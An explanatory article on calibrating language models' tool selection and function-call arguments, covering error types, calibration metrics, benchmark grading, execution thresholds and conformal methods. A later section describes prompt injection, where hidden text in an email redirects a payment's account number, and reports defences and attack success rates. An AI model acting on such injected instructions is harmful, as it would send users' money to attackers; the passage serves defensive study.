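# Calibration of Language Models' Tool Selection and Function-Call Arguments

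## What a tool call is, how it goes wrong, and what calibration means

A large language model produces text, so by itself it cannot look up an order, move money or delete a file. Function calling, or tool use, connects it to software that can. A developer describes a set of functions to the model, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of them, and a separate program runs the function.

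Several benchmarks measure how often models get tool calls right. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* that accuracy does not show which particular calls a model has probably got wrong. A confidence score is a number that should rise with the chance that a call is correct. If the score were good enough, software could use it to hold back doubtful calls before they do any harm.

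### A refund, from request to execution

Suppose an online shop has an automated assistant. The developer lists functions in the prompt, the text the model reads before it writes. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the arguments and their types. This shop has four functions: `get_order(order_id)` returns the items and prices in an order, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)` sends money back to the customer's card, `issue_store_credit(order_id, amount)` gives a voucher instead, and `search_help_pages(query)` searches the shop's help pages.

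A customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The prompt doesn't include the price, so the model correctly starts by writing `get_order(order_id="4417")`. The shop's software parses that line, runs the lookup and appends the result to the prompt, which now lists a kettle at $38 and a toaster at $52. Given the longer prompt, the model writes `issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=38.00)`. The software runs this call too, the money leaves the shop's account, and the model writes an ordinary reply to the customer.

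After the model writes the refund call and before the software runs it, the software can compare a confidence score with a threshold, then either execute the call or pass it to a person. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which varies widely. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a lookup that returns Venus Williams's tennis record when the user asked about Serena's with a command to erase the whole file system when the user asked to remove a file named "slash.txt".

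### Five errors

The model may pick the wrong function, for instance `issue_store_credit` when the customer asked for money. Any call is also an error of this kind when no listed function can serve the request. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) reports that a model called `lawsuit_search` for the request "Find out about traffic laws in Texas". The three fine-tuned models it compares made such mistakes on 17, 11 and 6 of 240 requests. In these cases, the available function's name or parameters overlapped with the request.

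A model may choose the right function but still write a wrong argument value, such as a refund of $90, the price of the whole order. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from share trading: an order to sell when the user wanted to buy, and an order for 1,500 shares when the user wanted 150. These calls are well formed, so a syntax check would not catch the errors.

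An invented value is a wrong value that the model supplies when the conversation contains no correct one. For example, the customer gives no order number, and the model writes `order_id="12345"` when it should have asked for the number. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows models filling such gaps with placeholders like `my_token` and `card123`.

A tool call is unnecessary if the model could have answered the request correctly without the tool. If the customer asks what "refurbished" means and the model searches the help pages, the answer may well be right, but the shop has paid for a search and the customer has waited for it.

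A missed call is the reverse error. For example, the model tells a customer that her refund is on its way but never calls `issue_refund`. A score attached to proposed calls cannot catch this error because there is no call to score. Catching it requires scoring the decision not to call.

The five types can overlap. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' trading examples, the model skips the price lookup and places an order at $557.23 when the true price is $457.23. They classify this as "wrong function", though one could equally describe it as a missed call followed by an invented value. *PluginEval* (2026), a diagnostic benchmark, uses coarser categories (missing tools, parameter errors and needless calls) and assigns each failed request to exactly one. Error counts from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

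Ye and colleagues exclude from their measurements any outputs that are too malformed to parse, on average 3.4% of outputs on their combined tasks. They reason, sensibly, that a call can't do damage if it can't run.

### Where a score can come from

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the token probability is the one it assigned to the token it wrote. The probability of the whole call is the product of its token probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.95 and 0.80 give a product of about 0.75. Subramani and colleagues drop the formatting tokens, which appear in every call and only add noise, and use the product of the remaining probabilities as "raw confidence".

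Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls the spread. At a temperature of 1, the model's own probabilities apply unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. With sampling, the same request can therefore produce a right call on one run and a wrong one on the next. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated their queries 20 times on an earlier set of models, between 78% and 90% of each model's outcomes never changed, and the rest varied.

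A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at each token position, before the final layer turns it into probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a property, such as whether a request needs a tool.

Token probability measures how likely the model was to write that exact text, and it is easy to mistake for the probability that the text is correct. If a model splits its probability between "15 June" and "15th June", the call gets a low score even though the date is not in doubt.

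### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated when its values match observed frequencies: among calls that receive 0.8, about 80% are correct. Overconfidence means that the score exceeds the observed rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the mismatch into one number. One sorts the calls into bins by confidence, takes the gap between the share correct and the mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, with larger bins counting for more:

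ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of calls in bin b, N is the total number of calls, and a perfect score is zero. The score depends partly on where the bin edges fall. Smoothed ECE (smECE), which Subramani and colleagues prefer, uses no bins. It estimates the accuracy at each confidence level from a weighted average of calls with similar confidence, and it uses the data to set the width of that range.

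Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is whether correct calls score higher than incorrect ones, whatever the actual values. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct call scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. A risk-coverage curve gives the same kind of information in a more practical form. It plots the error rate among executed calls (the risk) against the fraction of calls executed (the coverage), with the most confident calls executed first. At 50% coverage, for example, the risk is the error rate among the most confident half of the calls.

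Ten refund calls, seven correct and three wrong, can show the difference between the two properties. One score gives every call 0.70, an example that Subramani and colleagues use as a warning. A second score gives the seven correct calls 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, and the three wrong ones 0.94, 0.93 and 0.93.

| | Constant score | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0.00 | 0.26 |
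| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Error rate, top seven calls executed | 30% on average | 0% |
| Error rate, all ten executed | 30% | 30% |
| Calls executed at a threshold of 0.9 | none | all ten, three of them wrong |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the calls that receive 0.70 are correct. It is also useless for choosing among calls, because any threshold lets through all ten or none. The overconfident score gets all 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong call in the right order, yet its mean is 0.96 against an accuracy of 0.70. A developer who took its values at face value would execute everything. (With bins narrow enough to separate every value, the same ten calls give an ECE of 0.30 instead of 0.26, which is the dependence on bins that smoothing tries to remove.)

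Poor ranking is the more serious of the two faults. A developer with labelled calls can correct inaccurate values by fitting an increasing curve from raw scores to observed frequencies, which leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues do this with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve on calls held back from training. No curve can fix the constant score, because that score contains no information about individual calls. AUROC is therefore usually the better measure to check first for a new score, provided that someone will have suitable labelled data to correct the values later.

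Ye and colleagues explain that AUROC, unlike accuracy, does not average across tasks. Suppose that on easy requests a correct call scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.8, while on hard requests a correct call scores 0.5 and a wrong one 0.4. AUROC is 1 within each group. Across all four calls, the correct hard call ranks below the wrong easy one, so AUROC drops to 0.75. A deployed system usually has one threshold for all its requests, so the pooled AUROC is the relevant one.

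### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

Ye and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both take their requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. Its basic categories present a single request and grade the response:

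- Simple: one function is available, and the model has to fill in its arguments (400 requests in Python, with smaller sets in Java and JavaScript).
- Multiple: several functions are available, and the model has to choose the right one (200).
- Parallel: the request needs several calls at once, as when a customer wants refunds on three orders (200).
- Parallel-Multiple: the request needs several calls, and the list includes functions that do not help (200).
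- Irrelevance: the function on offer cannot serve the request, and the correct output is no call (240).

A second, "live" group has similar categories but uses functions and prompts that users contributed. According to the published counts from EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, this group has 1,053 requests in the Multiple category but only 16 in Parallel and 24 in Parallel-Multiple, too few for a meaningful AUROC.

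In the multi-turn conversations, the model works on a simulated system, such as a file store or a travel account. There are four categories of 200 conversations each: a base set, a set with very long context, and two that test restraint. In the missing-parameter category, the benchmark's designers removed a required detail from one user turn, so the right response is to ask for it. In the missing-function category, they withheld a required function for one turn, so the right response is to say that the task is not currently possible. They supplied the missing detail or function on the next turn. Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" to mean choosing the right class of action in such situations. This differs from the agreement of probabilities with frequencies, so a separate term, action-class choice, avoids confusion.

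The current version of the benchmark is V4, which was announced on 17 July 2025 by Gorilla, the Berkeley project that maintains it. Gorilla's page for the official software package, *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, lists no later version with its March 2026 release. V4 added web search, memory and sensitivity to output format. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, agentic tasks now make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn tasks 30%, and the two single-turn groups and the hallucination tests 10% each. The overall score is therefore a poor guide to how well a model writes single calls, and researchers who study confidence do better to use the separate category scores.

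### How graders decide that a call is correct

Every measure above requires each call to be labeled correct or incorrect. Three labeling methods are common, and each one marks some correct calls as incorrect and some incorrect calls as correct.

BFCL checks single-turn calls by AST matching, in which a program parses the call into an abstract syntax tree and compares the function name, argument names, types and values with a reference answer. The check ignores spacing and argument order but rejects calls for many other harmless differences. Agarwal and colleagues found that it rejected a book search because two keywords came in the opposite order, a call that left out `page=0` although the documentation gives 0 as the default, and a timestamp without the final "Z" that marks universal time. It also rejected some calls with nested objects that were identical to the reference, because the checker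 had no entry for that data type.

How much the choice of checker matters depends on the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues regraded GPT-5.3-chat's responses to 2,351 single-turn BFCL requests with their own, more tolerant checker. It accepted 67 calls that BFCL's checker had rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's had accepted, which raised accuracy only from 84.1% to 86.7%. But 84.1% accuracy implies about 373 rejections, so by the tolerant checker's standard some 18% of the supposed errors were valid calls. This matters for calibration because a confidence score is supposed to identify errors. On xLAM-60K, a collection of 60,000 requests from Salesforce, switching to the tolerant checker raised accuracy from 17% to 82%. Accuracy measured with BFCL's checker on another dataset may therefore mostly reflect how the checker grades. The tolerant checker accepts some differently worded strings based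 on a similarity score, so it could also accept an argument that is close to correct but wrong.

The reference answer may be wrong. In ConFETTI, a set of 506 turns from human-written conversations, Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 references, including one that gave a checking account number when the user had asked about savings. In 85 requests, some of which overlap with those 71, the user gave a date without a year and the reference included an assumed year. A model that sensibly asked which year the user meant would have failed. Subramani and colleagues use an even stricter label: an exact match with a reference call that an older model, GPT-3.5-turbo, helped to produce.

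BFCL's second type of evaluation, as *APIGen* (2024) describes it, runs the generated call to verify that it works. This avoids disputes over how arguments are spelled. But in the refund example, `amount=90.00` and `amount=38.00` both run without error, so the absence of an error message proves little unless the grader also checks the result. Results can also change over time, because some of V3's executable tasks depend on outside services for data such as exchange rates and share prices. A valid call can fail if the service has changed or broken. NVIDIA's *Agentic Benchmarks* tells users to obtain access keys for these services. EvalScope's list of V4 tasks includes no separate group of executable single-turn tests.

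According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v3*, the grader for multi-turn conversations compares the state of the simulated system with the expected state at the end of each turn, and checks that the model's calls include the minimum necessary path. This gives credit to a model that reaches the goal by an unusual route. It can also pass a conversation in which the model invented a value and later recovered, so the result doesn't reveal the wrong choice.

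In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review complete records and compare their verdicts with the official ones. On BFCL V4, the experts disagreed with 40 of 200 labels, though the paper does not report how many of those were valid responses marked as failures. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the official grader wrongly failed eight of 112 tasks and wrongly passed three. In one of the wrong passes, which resembles the refund, a user asked to return two orders and the model transferred him to a human agent without making the return. The grader passed the conversation because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. These rates need some caution because two of the four authors work for CoreThink AI, the paper introduces a rival benchmark, and the audit covered one model per benchmark.

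### What a wrong label does to the measurements

A single grading error can distort the results for the ten refund calls. Suppose the grader rejects the correct call that scored 0.99 because the model left out a currency argument whose default was already right. The scores are unchanged, but there now appear to be six correct calls and four wrong ones. AUROC falls from 1.00 to 0.75, which makes an excellent ranking look mediocre, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy grows from 0.26 to 0.36. If the grader instead passes the wrong call that scored 0.94, AUROC stays at 1.00 and the gap shrinks to 0.16, so the score looks better calibrated than it is.

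Labelling errors can also be systematic. If a model splits its probability between two date formats and the grader accepts only one, low token probability will coincide with rejection even when the date is right. AUROC may then be too high, because the score is partly predicting which formats the grader accepts. An AUROC of 0.75 against AST labels could therefore come from a mediocre score and accurate labels, or from a better score and noisy labels. To tell which, a person has to check a sample of the rejected calls by hand.

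## How confident a model must be before a call is executed

Even with a good confidence score for the refund call, the shop still has to choose a threshold. Subramani and colleagues derive one from what the shop stands to gain or lose. They give each of four outcomes a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is:

| | The call is correct | The call is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software executes it | tp | fp |
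| Software withholds it | fn | tn |

If p is the probability that the call is correct, executing it yields p × tp + (1 − p) × fp on average, and withholding it yields p × fn + (1 − p) × tn. Executing is therefore better when p × (tp − fn) is larger than (1 − p) × (tn − fp). Solving for p gives the rule:

execute if p > (tn − fp) / ((tp − fn) + (tn − fp))

Here tn − fp is the benefit of stopping a wrong call, and tp − fn is the benefit of letting a correct one through. Multiplying all four utilities by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the threshold unchanged. The shop can therefore set the utility of an executed correct call to 1 and that of a withheld correct call to 0. Subramani and colleagues also set a withheld wrong call to 0, since nothing happens in either case. If an executed wrong call has utility −c, the threshold is c / (1 + c). Setting c to 1/9, 1 and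 9 gives thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

Suppose a wrong refund costs a shop nine times what a correct one is worth. If a correct refund counts as 1, a call with a true 95% chance of being correct yields 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 on average, so the software should run it. At 85%, the average is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so it should not. If the model gives 95% confidence to calls that are right only 80% of the time, the software will run them and the shop will lose an average of 1.0 per call (0.80 − 0.20 × 9). A calibrated score of 0.80 would prevent this loss because the software would not run the calls.

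Assigning a value of zero to a withheld call fits a system that then does nothing, but the shop passes doubtful refunds to an employee. If she always gets the refund right and her time takes 0.2 off the value, a withheld call is worth 0.8 whether or not the model was correct, and the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.98. The better the fallback, the more confident the model has to be. Using the same penalty for every error is also crude, because refunding $90 instead of $38 does less harm than refunding $9,000. Subramani and colleagues note that a more careful developer would set a separate utility for each pairing of intended and chosen action.

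### Expected tool-calling utility

The same utilities can be used to evaluate a confidence score. Expected tool-calling utility is the average payoff per proposed call when software follows the rule. Each correct call it executes earns 1, each wrong one earns −c, and each call it withholds earns 0. Executing no calls earns 0 whatever the value of c, so a negative result means it would be better to switch the tool off.

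Suppose a correct call earns 1 point and a wrong call loses 9, so the software runs only calls with confidence above 0.9. For the previous section's ten refund calls, seven correct and three wrong, the overconfident score ranks the calls perfectly but puts all ten above 0.9. The software runs them all and earns (7 − 27) / 10 = −2.0 points per call. With the constant score of 0.70, it runs none and earns 0. If the developer first corrected the overconfident values with a curve fitted on other calls, the software could run just the seven correct calls and earn 0.7, the maximum. If a wrong call loses only 1/9 of a point, both uncorrected scores earn 0.67, because running every call is nearly optimal. A confidence score therefore adds little when the penalty for mistakes is small. In Subramani and colleagues' tests with a penalty of 9, raw token probability earned between −0.32 and −1.53 per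 call on three Llama models.

To compare scores without committing to one error cost, they average the utility over thresholds from 0.001 to 0.999. They call this average an area under the curve, after AUROC, but it measures payoff rather than ranking. It weights all thresholds equally, but not all costs. Half of the thresholds correspond to costs below 1, and the last corresponds to a cost of 999, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the result. A developer who knows roughly what an error costs learns more from the utility at that cost.

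### Asking for confirmation

Researchers in semantic parsing, which turns sentences into programs, faced this choice before tool calling became common. *Confidence Modeling for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2018) used a confidence threshold to trade the share of requests answered against accuracy. *Did You Mean...?* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2023) introduced the DidYouMean system, which executes a program when confidence is high. When confidence is low, it translates the program back into plain English and asks the user whether that is what they meant.

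They tested it on SMCalFlow, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, and took the lowest token probability in each program as its confidence. They searched for the best single threshold on validation data and found it to be 0.40. By the rule above, if the scores are calibrated, this threshold implies that a wrong program does only two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. That ratio may suit a calendar, but it would not suit the robots they mention as a motivation, and they leave the right threshold to each task.

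For the user study they drew 100 programs with confidence below 0.6, spread evenly over that range, so most were wrong. Three crowd workers judged each paraphrase, and the majority accepted 68. The system could then run the original program or parse the accepted paraphrase afresh. From the published counts one can work out the total payoff at different error costs, if asking is free:

| Policy | Correct programs run | Wrong programs run | Payoff at cost 1/9 | Payoff at cost 1 | Payoff at cost 9 |
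|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 33 | 67 | +26 | −34 | −570 |
| Run only above 0.40 | 16 | 16 | +14 | 0 | −128 |
| Ask, then run the original | 31 | 37 | +27 | −6 | −302 |
| Ask, then parse the paraphrase | 40 | 28 | +37 | +12 | −212 |

Asking and re-parsing is the best policy when the penalty for running a wrong program is low or moderate. It also yields more correct programs than running everything, because a cleaner wording sometimes produces a better parse. But 28 of the 68 programs that ran after a confirmation were still wrong, so at a penalty of 9 the system should have run none of the 68. Confirmation was a weak check partly because two different programs sometimes produced the same English paraphrase, and partly because the workers were judging somebody else's request. For a refund, the question to the customer should at least state the order, the amount and where the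 money will go.

Offering workers a list of paraphrases did not help much. In a separate sample of 100, they picked from the list 93 times, and their choices corrected five wrong programs but replaced four correct ones with wrong ones.

### Conformal prediction for choosing a tool

The threshold rule works only if the probabilities are right. Conformal prediction needs no such assumption. It takes any score, good or bad, and returns a set of candidate tools that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues (2025), in *Prune 'n Predict*, apply it to tool choice by presenting the available functions as a multiple-choice question. The procedure for the shop would be:

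1. Collect a calibration set, say 99 past requests for which someone has recorded the correct tool.
2. For each request, note the probability that the model gave to the correct tool, whether or not it was the model's favourite.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the fifth smallest as the cutoff. In general, with n requests and a permitted miss rate α, it is number (n + 1) × α from the bottom, rounded down.
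4. For a new request, keep every tool whose probability reaches the cutoff.

If the cutoff is 0.12 and the model gives `issue_refund` 0.55, `issue_store_credit` 0.38 and the other two tools less than 0.05 each, the set contains `issue_refund` and `issue_store_credit`.

If the new request comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its correct tool is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The guarantee holds because the score reaches the cutoff in 95 of those places. The only assumption is that the requests are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

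The guarantee is only that the set contains the correct tool 95% of the time. The model's first choice can be wrong far more than 5% of the time, and even a useless score meets the guarantee, because the set then includes nearly every tool. The 95% is also an average over all requests, so the rate can be lower for hard ones. Finally, the method as described assumes that one of the listed tools is correct. If no function can do what the customer wants, no set of candidates will contain the right answer.

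Vishwakarma and colleagues tested the method on ToolAlpaca, a collection of simulated tool-use tasks. They removed the arguments, fixed the number of available functions at 4, 10 or 15, and calibrated on 774 requests. (They report a test set of 1,040, but the percentages in their tables fit 856.) After computing the candidate set, they asked the model again with only those candidates listed. In one example, a user wanted information on a video-game character named Chandlo. The model first chose a keyword search over characters, but switched to the correct function, `getCharacterInfo`, when only those two remained.

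The table gives the results when the score is the model's own probability for each option, with a target of 95%:

| Model | Tools offered | Mean set size | Correct tool in set | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after asking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 4 | 1.17 | 97.1% | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| | 10 | 1.51 | 95.2% | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| | 15 | 1.97 | 96.5% | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Phi-3 mini | 4 | 1.07 | 95.3% | 92.8% | 92.6% |
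| | 10 | 1.25 | 95.6% | 87.5% | 90.9% |
| | 15 | 1.68 | 98.4% | 86.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 4 | 1.12 | 95.7% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| | 10 | 2.05 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| | 15 | 3.54 | 96.1% | 88.0% | 88.6% |

The sets contained the correct tool at least as often as guaranteed. Asking again helped by up to 6.4 percentage points when there were many tools to confuse, but made no significant difference with four tools, or for Gemma-2 with 15. These are small models from 2024, and a stronger model would have fewer first-round errors to correct.

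The size of the set matters more than the second answer when deciding whether to execute a call. A simple policy is to run a call only when the set contains a single tool. With 15 tools available, Gemma-2 produced a single-tool set on 28% of requests, and 95.0% of those choices were right. Vishwakarma and colleagues also trained a small network on the model's last hidden layer to make the sets smaller. This raised the share of single-tool sets to 71%, with 95.5% of those choices right. If a correct call scores +1, a wrong call −9 and no call 0, running every first choice would average −0.20 per request. The single-tool policy would average +0.14 with the model's own probabilities and +0.39 with the trained scores. Both versions of the policy used the same coverage target, so the difference between them is due entirely to how well the scores separate tools. All these figures exclude errors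 in the arguments, which would add to the total.

### A bound on average harm can miss one kind of argument

Arguments do not come from a short list, so a set of candidates is rarely practical for them. Conformal risk control bounds an average loss instead. Let the loss be 1 when the software lets through a harmful value and 0 otherwise, and let α be the risk budget, the highest average loss that the developer will accept. The developer picks the most permissive threshold for which

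(harmful values let through in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as harmful. With 99 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the threshold may let through four harmful values. With a budget of 1%, it may let through none, and with fewer than 99 cases, no threshold meets that budget.

This loss is averaged over every case, including those that the software blocks. If the software runs five of 100 calls and one of the five is wrong, the average loss is only 1%, but the error rate among executed calls is 20%. A developer who cares about executed calls needs a bound on that error rate. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026), which studies database queries, cites a result by Kotte that if a model errs at rate μ and the permitted error rate among answered requests is α, the system must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of requests. If three in ten refunds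 are wrong and the limit is 5%, the system must abstain on at least 26% of requests, even if its confidence score perfectly separates correct calls from wrong ones. As the paper's title suggests, the reported risk also depends on the labels used for calibration. A bound computed from AST matching applies to mismatches with the reference, some of which are valid calls.

A more serious problem arises when one budget covers all arguments. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. For example, a user asks an assistant to pay an emailed invoice, and hidden text in the email changes the account number. The assistant may properly copy the amount from the email, but it should never use the email to determine who gets the money.

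Suppose a system fills in 1,000 arguments, of which 120 are targets such as recipients and account numbers, about the same proportion as in their data. A 1% budget over all arguments permits ten harmful values. All ten could be account numbers, so more than 8% of the targets could be harmful even though the system is within its budget. In general, if a kind of argument makes up a share s of the total, a budget of α allows its rate of harmful values to reach α / s. To keep the rate for targets to 1% using only an overall budget, the developer would have to cut that budget to about 0.12%, and the software would then block many harmless arguments.

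Their remedy is to give each role (target, credential, command, content and so on) its own budget and threshold. They tested it on recorded runs of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, under attack in two benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the latter covering banking, office work, Slack and travel. For each argument, they computed how much more it resembled the untrusted text than the user's request. This score had an AUROC of 0.71 for targets. It measures outside influence rather than the model's confidence, but the calibration step would work the same way for a confidence score.

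The overall average failed most clearly on InjecAgent. With a 10% budget for all arguments, GPT-4o-mini's overall rate of harmful values was only 2.9%, yet every attacked target got through. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o let through 10.5% of harmful targets under a 10% overall budget and none with separate thresholds. That comparison favors separate thresholds, because their budget for targets was ten times tighter. In a fairer test, four single-threshold methods were tuned to the same 1% budget for targets. Their rates of harmful targets ranged from 0% to 21.2% across models, compared with 0% to 0.3% for separate thresholds. However, the score in that test had access to the attacker's text, which no deployed system would have.

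Safety came at a high price in completed tasks:

| Method on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One fixed threshold per argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
| Conformal control, one overall budget | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| Conformal control, separate budgets | 0.0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

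Compared with the fixed threshold, separate budgets prevent 2.1 more successful attacks per 100 attacked runs but complete about 17 fewer tasks per 100. Even if every run were attacked, this tradeoff would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did more than eight times the harm of a lost task. If the software resets flagged values to trusted ones instead of rejecting the call, completion rises to 25.2%, still below the fixed threshold's 32.3%. Both estimates come from recorded runs, so they don't account for what the model might have done after a call was rejected.

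A separate budget for each role also requires enough examples of that role. The calibration sets contained between 0 and 22 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but a 1% budget requires at least 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee then applies only to the pool as a whole, so errors on credentials alone could still exceed the budget. No harmful credential got through in their tests.

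### When calibration data do not resemble deployment

All these guarantees assume that future calls are exchangeable with the calibration data. A shop that calibrates in October on calls about cracked kettles will handle gift returns in January, perhaps with a new model and two new functions. Calls within a conversation also depend on one another, since a wrong lookup leads to a wrong refund. *CORA* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to actions on a phone screen, identifies both dependence over time and changes in the data as difficulties for conformal methods. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gets around the dependence by treating a whole run as the unit, but then the runs themselves have to be exchangeable.

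ToolAlpaca is a mild test of whether the cutoff works for new APIs (families of related functions). The calibration and test data had no APIs in common, and the sets still contained the correct tool about as often as guaranteed. But the number of options was the same in both, and Vishwakarma and colleagues list a varying number of tools as an unsolved problem for the cutoff.

Rahman and colleagues tested harder changes. If a threshold meets budget α on the old data, its expected loss on new data is at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. A distance of 0.05 raises a 2% bound to 7%, and developers seldom know the distance. In practice, separate conformal thresholds for each role did better than this bound guarantees. They always stayed within a 2% budget when reused unchanged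 on eight new combinations of models and attacks, while a single conformal threshold did so 57.5% of the time. Separate thresholds without the conformal correction did just as well in these tests, so the improvement came from separating thresholds by role. The correction did help with unfamiliar tools. Separate thresholds met the budget in all 24 combinations of model and tool suite with the correction, and in 19 without it.

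Results were worse when the attacker's exact words no longer appeared in the text the model read. The AUROC of a detector based on overlapping text fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is below chance. A single threshold set on the old attacks let through harmful targets at a rate of 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate down to 0.04% and met the guarantee, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless arguments.

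Recalibration also needs labelled examples from the new conditions. The shop learns about withheld refunds from the employee who handles them, but it may never hear about a wrong refund that went through, because a customer who receives $90 instead of $38 has little reason to complain. The shop therefore also has to check a random sample of executed calls to keep its threshold valid.

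## Token probabilities and repeated samples as confidence scores

The threshold rule and the conformal methods both start from an existing confidence score, and both are more useful when that score separates right calls from wrong ones. Token probabilities require the least extra computation, because the model already computes them while writing the call. Software can also send the same request several times and check whether the calls agree, which takes more computation. Scores from repeated samples have performed well on prose answers. Ye and colleagues tested whether this holds for function calls and found no clear advantage for sampling.

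The experiments used eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters: four from the Qwen family, three from Gemma and one Ministral. Each model answered the BFCL requests once with greedy decoding, and AST matching labelled each answer correct or incorrect. The model then wrote ten more answers to each request at temperature 1. Each score was used to predict whether the greedy answer was correct.

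### Scoring one refund call

Suppose the shop's model writes `issue_refund(order_id="4417", amount=38.00)` in 20 tokens and gives 18 of them a probability of 1. The token that opens the quotation marks has a probability of 0.6 because the model could also have used single quotation marks, which the software treats the same way. The token "38" has a probability of 0.8, and the remaining 0.2 is on "90", the price of the whole order.

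Three scores use only the token probabilities of this greedy answer:

- G-NLL, the greedy negative log-likelihood, adds up −log p over all tokens. Here that is −ln 0.6 − ln 0.8 = 0.73, which corresponds to a whole-call probability of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- Average token uncertainty divides the same sum by the number of tokens. The result corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.48^(1/20), or 0.96.
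- Maximum token uncertainty looks only at the least likely token, which has a probability of 0.6.

The shop cares about the amount, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8. None of the three scores is 0.8, but the product of the non-formatting tokens' probabilities is. Formatting can also reverse the ranking of two calls. If the quotation mark in a second refund has a probability of 0.95 and the amount only 0.55, the whole-call probability is 0.52. The second refund then looks slightly safer than the first, although the model gave its amount a much lower probability.

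Other scores use the ten samples to estimate entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, measured in nats, and it is zero when one output has all the probability. If the quotation mark and the amount vary independently, four texts are possible, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, and the entropy is 1.17 nats.

Semantic entropy groups outputs that mean the same thing and measures entropy over the groups. Grouping by exact text leaves all four texts separate, while grouping by AST merges texts that differ only in their quotation marks. That leaves a $38 refund (0.8) and a $90 refund (0.2), and the entropy falls to 0.50, which means more than half of the original uncertainty came from punctuation. Ye and colleagues weight each group either by the probabilities of its samples or by the number of samples it contains.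 The second version, discrete semantic entropy, needs no token probabilities. Predictive entropy does no grouping, and they compute it as the average token uncertainty of the ten samples.

To compute P(True), Ye and colleagues show the model its greedy answer, list the ten samples as brainstormed ideas, and ask whether the answer is A (true) or B (false). The score is the probability of the token "A", so the model never has to write a number. The last score is the length of the answer in tokens, which they include as a check. If length did well, the test would be rewarding short answers rather than knowledge of errors.

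### Results on the BFCL tasks

The table gives the AUROC of each score, averaged over the eight models. Semantic entropy here uses exact text.

| Requests | G-NLL | Average token | Least likely token | Semantic entropy | Predictive entropy | P(True) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
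| Parallel | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Parallel-Multiple | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| All four combined | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Simple + Irrelevance | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| All four + Irrelevance | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

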